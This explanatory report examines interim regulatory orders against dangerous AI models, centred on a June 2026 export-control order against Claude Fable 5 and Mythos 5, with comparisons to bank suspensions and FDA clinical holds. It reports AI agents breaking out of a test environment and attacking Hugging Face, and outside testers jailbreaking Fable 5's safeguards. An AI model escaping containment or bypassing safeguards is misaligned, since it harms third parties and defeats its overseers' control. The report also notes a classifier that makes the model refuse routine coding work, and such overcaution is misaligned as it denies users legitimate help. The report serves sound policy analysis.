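# Interim and Emergency Orders Restricting Dangerous AI Models Before Full Review

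## What an interim order is and why regulators use one

An interim order is a binding restriction that a regulator imposes on a product, person or activity, based on the evidence it has, before finishing its full review. These orders have many names in statutes, including suspension, clinical hold, emergency order and, in the European Union, interim measures. Regulators of food, drugs, aircraft and banks have used them for decades, and lawmakers are now writing versions for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

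Regulators use interim orders because a full review of a dangerous product takes months or years. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American law could accommodate government approval of AI models before release, using existing regulators as templates. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through laboratory work, human trials and a formal review, and continues to monitor it after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. Even a narrow question can take a year to decide. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Lewis Powell recorded the government's concession that disabled workers contesting the loss of their benefits waited 10 to 11 months between requesting a hearing and receiving a decision. Counted from the day the payments stopped, the wait exceeded a year.

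Evidence of danger can turn up in an afternoon, when an inspector finds spoiled meat or a researcher finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. If the product needs approval before sale, the regulator can keep it off the market during the review. AI models in the United States need no such approval. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI does not authorize mandatory clearance before release. A model can therefore be released before any official review is finished, and unless the company cooperates, an interim order is then the only way to restrict it in the meantime.

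### The stages

Most interim powers follow the same stages: a trigger, an order, notice, a hearing, and then either a final decision or an automatic end. The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) provide example dates for these stages.

The trigger is the set of facts, or the official finding, that the law requires before a regulator may act. By statute, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, could suspend a bank officer charged with a serious crime of dishonesty if it also found that his staying on might threaten depositors or public confidence in the bank. On December 10, 1986, a federal grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of a small bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the FDIC. The FDIC made the required finding and suspended him on January 20, 1987, without hearing him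 first. Notice reached him on January 26. On January 30 his lawyer asked for an immediate hearing, and officials scheduled one for 19 days later. The FDIC then had up to 60 days to decide whether to continue the suspension.

An order can end when a final decision replaces it or when the regulator withdraws it (rescission). Some statutes also set a date on which the order lapses, so the agency loses the restriction if it does nothing. Mallen's suspension had no such date and was to last until the courts had finally disposed of the criminal charge or the FDIC lifted it. A court can also suspend an order while someone challenges it, which lawyers call a stay. Mallen sued on February 6 and obtained something similar on February 17, when a federal judge blocked the suspension the day before the scheduled hearing. The hearing never took place, and the Supreme Court reversed the judge fifteen months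 later.

The case shows why agencies want such powers and why courts limit them. The FDIC first tried the ordinary route, holding long hearings in the autumn of 1986 on whether to suspend Mallen for misconduct, but the administrative judge withdrew from the case before ruling. The 1966 version of the emergency power, however, had given a suspended officer no hearing before or after the suspension. A court found that unconstitutional in 1976, and in 1978 Congress added a hearing and a standard for the FDIC to apply.

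### Mistaken orders and missed dangers

A regulator acting on partial evidence can make two kinds of mistake. It can issue an order against something that a full review would have found acceptable, or it can act too late or not at all and so fail to prevent harm. Perez illustrates both with an escalator's stop button. At a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026, a man fell and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. But anyone can press the button, with or without cause, and a sudden halt can injure riders.

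There is a tradeoff between the two errors. If the law requires stronger evidence before an order, regulators will issue fewer mistaken orders but miss more dangers. The tradeoff can be expressed as a break-even probability, the chance of real danger above which acting first is expected to do less harm than waiting. Some design choices partly avoid this tradeoff. A quick hearing shortens the life of a mistaken order and gives up little protection, since the restriction stays in place until the hearing officer rules.

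How often each error happens with AI is hard to measure. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. This doesn't show that missed dangers are the more common error, because a collection of harms leaves out harmless systems that someone wrongly shut down. The study is more useful for showing what was missing when a stop was possible but absent. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional authority. For physical harms and for agentic systems (AI that takes actions on its own, such as running code or moving money), it was mostly the technical means, which an interim order would not have supplied.

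### Classifying, restricting, pausing

An interim order against an AI model can do three rather different things.

The mildest interim order classifies the model provisionally, so that legal duties apply while the company disputes the label. EU law comes close to this without an order. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that the company may then argue that its model is an exception. The model stays available during the dispute.

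An order can also restrict who may use a model, or for what. Such a restriction can affect more people than it targets. In June 2026, the US ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Finally, an order can pause a model's release or its training. Mark and Scher write that a government could hold a model back during training, before the company publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model), or before it sells access over the internet. The timing matters because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A pause in training takes nothing away from existing users, but the regulator must decide before anyone can test the finished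 model.

### Why the law allows action before a hearing

American constitutional law normally entitles people to some kind of hearing before the government permanently takes their property. In three decisions, the Supreme Court has explained when the hearing may come afterwards.

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage company so they could destroy it as unfit to eat. The company objected that the poultry would keep for three months, long enough for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). It ruled that inspectors may destroy unfit food without a prior hearing, but the owner can sue afterwards, and the inspectors must then prove that the food was unfit.

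*Mathews v. Eldridge* set out the general test, under which a court weighs three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong result, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Under this test, the Court let the government stop disability payments before a full hearing, partly because such decisions usually depended on medical reports and partly because workers who eventually won received the missed payments.

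In *Mallen*, the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days between a bank officer's request for a hearing and the decision. It considered the harm that delay does to the person, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the interim decision was mistaken. The Court thought a mistake unlikely because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause to believe that Mallen had committed a felony.

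How well this reasoning applies to AI models is debatable. Back pay compensates a benefits recipient almost fully, and a jury can determine the value of poultry. The losses to an AI company and its customers from a month offline are much harder to calculate, let alone recover. Also, no body like a grand jury reviews an agency's suspicion of a model before the agency issues an order. By the logic of *Mallen*, an order based on the agency's own untested finding should be followed by a hearing in less than 90 days.

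A short order can end before the government has to prove its case. The Court had addressed this problem in a 1979 decision about a horse trainer who was likely to serve all of a 15-day state suspension before the state had to prove anything. It held that he was due a hearing without appreciable delay.

The Chicago case is also relevant to scope. When the company refused to hand over the barrels, the inspectors shut down its entire business, although their power to seize the suspect goods did not include a power to close the warehouse. The company's lawyer did not press the point, but the Court remarked that the closure seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible".

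### What the evidence about a model looks like

The trigger for an interim order on an AI model is usually a capability determination, an official finding that the model can do something dangerous enough to have legal consequences. The finding can draw on test results, reports that safeguards have failed, and incidents, but this evidence tends to be incomplete at first.

Tests of a model include red-teaming, in which testers attack it as an adversary would, and human uplift tests, which measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Uplift is close to what a regulator worried about weapons would want to know, but Schwab and colleagues found uplift testing in only two of the instruments they examined, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a British document on how the government evaluates models. Most of the provisions they collected name a test without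 saying what result would count as failing it, so an official still has to decide whether a result meets the trigger. Outside evaluators also report inconsistent access to models and a testing period of days, not weeks. Testing can show that a dangerous ability exists, but finding none in a few days is only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

A jailbreak is narrower evidence. It shows that one route past the safeguards works, but not how many other routes exist, how much skill they take, or whether the model then gives help that other public models would not.

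The first account of an incident can be badly wrong, even though incidents look like the firmest evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Early accounts described a single system that had strayed in pursuit of its test objective. By August 26, investigations that Perez cites had reported that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. A regulator acting in late July would have been right that something serious had happened, but an order aimed at one stray agent would have missed most of the problem.

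Developers hold much of this evidence and largely decide whether to share it. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators a legal right to access the evidence a stop would be based on.

### Which evaluation bodies can act on what they find

Someone must also have the power to turn a finding into an order. Schwab and colleagues looked for that power in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models. These are the European Union, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru. The survey excludes the United States, China, and defense and national security rules. It covers instruments published up to July 30, 2026 and records powers that exist on paper, whether or not anyone uses them. They chose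 the jurisdictions deliberately, so the results do not describe the rest of the world.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models. Only one of these bodies, the EU's European AI Office, can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute runs some of the most extensive testing in the sample, but it has no statutory mandate, tests the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot make a company change a model.

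Other governments in the survey also have some enforcement powers. The United Arab Emirates has two AI authorities that can enforce rules, though neither is an evaluation body, and nearly half of the 144 governance bodies in the survey have some power of enforcement. Most of these bodies existed before they were given AI duties. A financial supervisor, for example, can act against a bank that uses a dangerous model but has no authority over the company that built it. Testers without powers of their own would have to persuade another authority whose remit happens to cover the danger before anyone could issue an order.

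## The June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Department of Commerce includes both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used those rules to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

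### The voluntary review of June 2

Ten days before the export-control order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials would help choose.

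The framework does not authorize agencies to require a license or clearance, but section 5 of the executive order preserves their existing legal powers. These include export control, so Commerce could still require a license under an older statute. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, considered the American approach comparatively light-touch. They found no penalty for not participating, but warned that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

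Anthropic released its models on June 9, before the agencies had built the framework, which they had until August to finish. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the executive order's first test case.

### From release to shutdown

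Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. It offered Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

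According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company told officials the release date several times and heard no objection. People close to the matter said in a Financial Times report, published in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, that agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days earlier.

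Outside testers soon got past some of the safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads red-teaming at Britain's AI Security Institute, posted on June 9 that his team had developed a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours of access. After two more days, it also worked some of the time on tasks in which the model acts over several steps. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes him as reporting "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful behavior at once.

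The order stemmed from a finding by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, that Fable 5 could be prompted to point out security flaws in software. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, according to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

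An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios's source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. Lutnick's letter containing the written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The 90 minutes had run out nearly three hours earlier, so some reports are wrong to attach that deadline to the written order. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

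Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain an individual license before any export or transfer of either model to any country, or to any foreign person anywhere. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg account of the letter carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also shut out many of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

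Some users who lost access were working on the problem that had prompted the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while still evaluating the models. Its testers were well placed to tell Commerce how far a jailbreak of Fable 5 could go.

### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS can privately notify a single company by letter that it needs a license for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement binds the company immediately. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, is faster than the usual process for controlling a new product, in which an agency writes a rule, publishes it and takes comments.

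BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers, and a public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). But the June letter was unprecedented in scale, covering every foreign person in the world, including those living in the United States.

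The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) quotes him explaining that "is informed" letters, which impose a license requirement, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments do review license applications.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce establish interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including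 China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order neatly. The statute sets a process for interim controls. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, on what authority it had skipped them. The order was a confidential letter that took effect on arrival, which ruled out public notice, and Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed it.

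Section 744.22(b) concerns foreign military intelligence, but the order also covered hospitals in Britain and programmers in Canada. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. However, they know of no precedent for using that concern to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

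### Is using a model remotely an export?

Even if both provisions covered AI models, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic was exporting something. The regulations apply to goods, software and "technology". Under their deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

Model weights fit export-control rules best, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes them as the technology item itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses Fable 5 over the internet. A control on the weights alone would therefore have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to repair the safeguards, but not ordinary users. To reach those users, Commerce had to treat sending a prompt and receiving an answer as an export.

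BIS had long taken the opposite view of cloud software. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau concluded that remote use is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release. Congress seems to have read the law the same way, since in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, because legislators also pass laws to settle doubts. The opinions carry more weight because BIS wrote them, and they were still on its website in June.

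Commerce could answer in two ways. One relies on distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. If enough answers let a foreign laboratory copy much of what the model can do, selling access starts to resemble transferring the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this argument by analogy with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

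The other answer is that the model's outputs could themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. On this reading, Rozenshtein argues, an output that helped someone build such a tool could qualify, and it plainly reaches the user. But the theory covers only the dangerous outputs, while Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that they would help to build. A blanket ban would then make sense only as a precaution against filters that let dangerous outputs through, and the legal question would depend on how serious the jailbreak was.

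Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the letter, concludes that its backing "appears novel and uncertain". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". These views are closer than they sound, because Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use is an export. Commerce has a reasonable case for controlling weights and a possible one for controlling certain outputs. Its case is weakest for controlling all foreign use, the part of the order that mattered to almost everyone.

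### Two accounts of the evidence

The administration's fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, in a June 13 post. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces part of it. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account he refused. Sacks said that the administration issued the order reluctantly and that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition. Other officials complained about the company's attitude. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic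 had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

Anthropic disputed almost all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull the model. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

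On June 30 Anthropic reported that in its tests several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's report. In one case, which the June 12 statement had not mentioned, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

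Anthropic had reason to play down the report it was testing, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read a copy that Anthropic showed her and wrote in a post, "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma (2026), *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She considered the prompts ordinary questions from people defending their systems. On June 14, a group of security researchers sent an open letter asking the government to reconsider, which AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) describes. Commerce appears to have published no test results, so Anthropic's account of what the technique produced is better supported.

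That doesn't quite settle whether the order was reasonable, because the two sides seem to have been assessing different risks. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak gave users that other tools didn't. Officials were more concerned with the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, any way around Fable 5's safeguards is alarming, even if it first yields something trivial, because someone may extend it. The British team's progress in two days gave some reason to worry. An attempt to extend Amazon's technique to the abilities that only Mythos has would have tested that worry. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30. The government has published no evidence that contradicts either claim.

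Officials may also have had other motives for the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that the White House never mentioned Chinese access in their talks. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic gave more organizations access to Mythos. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, publicly celebrated the order, while Sacks denied any link to that dispute. If one of these concerns drove the decision, Anthropic was not addressing the actual reason for the order when it argued over Amazon's report.

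CAISI should have been able to explain some of the basis for the order. When a member of Congress asked about Jassy's call at the July hearing, Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI.

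CAISI's view became public only through Anthropic's post of June 30, after the order had ended. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI seems to have published no report of its own, so the public cannot check the wording, see the tests or learn whether CAISI advised Lutnick before June 12. If Anthropic summarized the conclusion fairly, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure was the apparent reason for the order. Strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, but officials would then have had to say what it was.

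### What the order left out

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. Anthropic had to work out the government's concerns from conversations and a report it had obtained, and the public could read the order only because Bloomberg got a copy. Confidentiality may be sensible while a flaw is still open, since a published explanation could help attackers, but that doesn't explain withholding the evidence from the company that had to fix the flaw.

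Commerce also stated no standard for how severe a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model offline. Anthropic argued that a rule against any narrow jailbreak would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Financial Times it was widely agreed that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials nevertheless insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no company could provide. Without a stated standard, OpenAI and Google could not tell which test result would bring them a similar letter.

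The restriction applied "until further notice". Without a lapse date, Commerce could leave the models offline by doing nothing.

No official had to hear Anthropic's side, either before the order or within a fixed time after it. The company could apply for a license, and Lutnick explained how, but applying would not let it contest the finding behind the license requirement. Anthropic negotiated instead, flying technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on June 15. By June 16, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Two days later the four House members were still asking what criteria Commerce would use to lift the order, on what timetable, and who in the administration would decide.

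The suspended banker in *Mallen* had a formal finding against him and a right to a hearing and a decision within 90 days. Anthropic got its models back much sooner than that, but it did so by bargaining, and no one was required to issue a ruling.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported letting government officials block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

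Because the order relied on export law, it restricted who could have the models, whereas the complaint was about what Fable 5 would do for anyone who prompted it in a certain way. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, it could have complied with the letter of the order while leaving the jailbreak available to American criminals. Toner objected that the order kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defense just when they were supposed to be doing so.

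### Exemption, withdrawal and conditions

The government loosened the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies benefited, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained under the full restriction. The version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the government was concerned about who held the model, because Anthropic could name every organization using Mythos 5.

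Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The public learned little about why the order began or ended. In announcing the decision, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the president's executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any power to require approval.

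*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions of the withdrawal, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. In its own post, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to share information quickly about significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

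The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's classifiers already blocked some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier mistakenly flags even more routine coding and debugging requests.

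The 99 percent figure measures performance against one known technique, not how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. If weaker models could already do everything Amazon had demonstrated, blocking that technique added little to public safety. Fable 5 also refuses more harmless work than it did on June 9, so some of the harm to users has continued after the order ended.

The episode also produced a draft answer to the question of severity. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, proposed to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

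- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can obtain the technique.

For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. The company was also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

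A regulator could use these criteria to explain an order, and Commerce had nothing comparable in June. But Anthropic did not specify how the four scores combine, or at what total a government should act. The first criterion, capability gain, also adopts Anthropic's position in the June dispute. A technique that gets a very powerful model to do something a weaker one can also do scores low, even if an official is worried about what else the powerful model could do. Because companies whose products are at stake wrote the draft, someone else should scrutinize the definition before it becomes a legal trigger.

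### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order, did not challenge it in court, and was not a party to the lawsuit that one of its customers filed. The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, asking the court to vacate the order and saying it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

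Legion argued that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Its complaint also invoked the sanctions statute's protection for "informational materials", according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could never regain the competitive position it lost while the models were offline.

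Commerce lifted the order a week after the filing, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, later said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No judge ruled on that question, or on whether remote use of a model is an export.

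Like the horse trainer's 15-day suspension, the order ended before anyone had to justify it. The company with the most at stake had strong reasons to negotiate rather than sue, and the customer that did sue no longer needed a ruling once the models were available again.

### The other developer's staged release

On the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI announced three new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and at the government's request it released them first to a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group had about 20 organizations, all approved by the government.

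OpenAI called the step voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's case. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the company had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable shutdown, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick two days before the launch. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

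A staged release before launch disrupts far less than an order after it. No business depended on GPT-5.6 yet, and officials had time to examine it while few people were using it. The staged release resembles the 30-day review in the June 2 executive order, except that the agencies had not finished designing that review. The request to OpenAI had no published criteria, and the company could promise wider access only "in the coming weeks".

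It is also hard to call a request voluntary when it comes two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's best models. One person familiar with the June 12 order had told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", since companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. BIS can still use those tools without a stated standard, a time limit or a hearing, though the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would make its own procedure exclusive.

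## FDA clinical holds on drug trials

A clinical hold is an order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one already under way. FDA can issue a hold without a hearing and with no end date, as was also true of the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days and, once the company has dealt with the problem, respond within another 30. The agency wrote the procedure into its regulations in 1987. It now issues hundreds of holds a year, enough for researchers to measure what causes them and how long they last.

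### From application to hold

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send FDA an investigational new drug application. It describes how the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) makes the drug, the results of animal tests, and how the trial will run. Under the current rules in the eCFR, the sponsor must then wait 30 days. If FDA does nothing in that time, the trial may begin.

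FDA can impose a hold during the wait or at any later point. A Phase 1 trial is usually a drug's first test in people and mainly examines safety. FDA may hold one if it finds that:

- participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the doctors running the trial lack the training or experience for it;
- the brochure that informs those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
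- the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks;
- the trial concerns a life-threatening disease and, with some exceptions, shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring.

Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials test whether the drug works, usually in progressively larger groups. FDA can hold them on any of the same grounds, and also when the trial's plan is clearly too flawed to meet its objectives. Further grounds apply to trials without an adequate comparison group, and several do not concern danger from the drug. For example, FDA may stop such a trial because it is drawing patients away from a better-designed one.

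The law requires sponsors to report trouble in a running trial, so FDA does not have to discover it by itself. Sponsors have 7 days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that they suspect the drug caused, and 15 days for other serious and unexpected reactions. A single case is enough to require a report if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some liver injuries are.

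Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor before it issues a hold. FDA tells reviewers at its biologics center, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, to identify fixable problems in a new application early enough to resolve them within the 30-day review period. The reviewing division's director, or someone acting for the director, can order a hold by telephone, naming the trials it covers and briefly explaining why. The full written explanation must follow as soon as possible, and no later than 30 days after the order.

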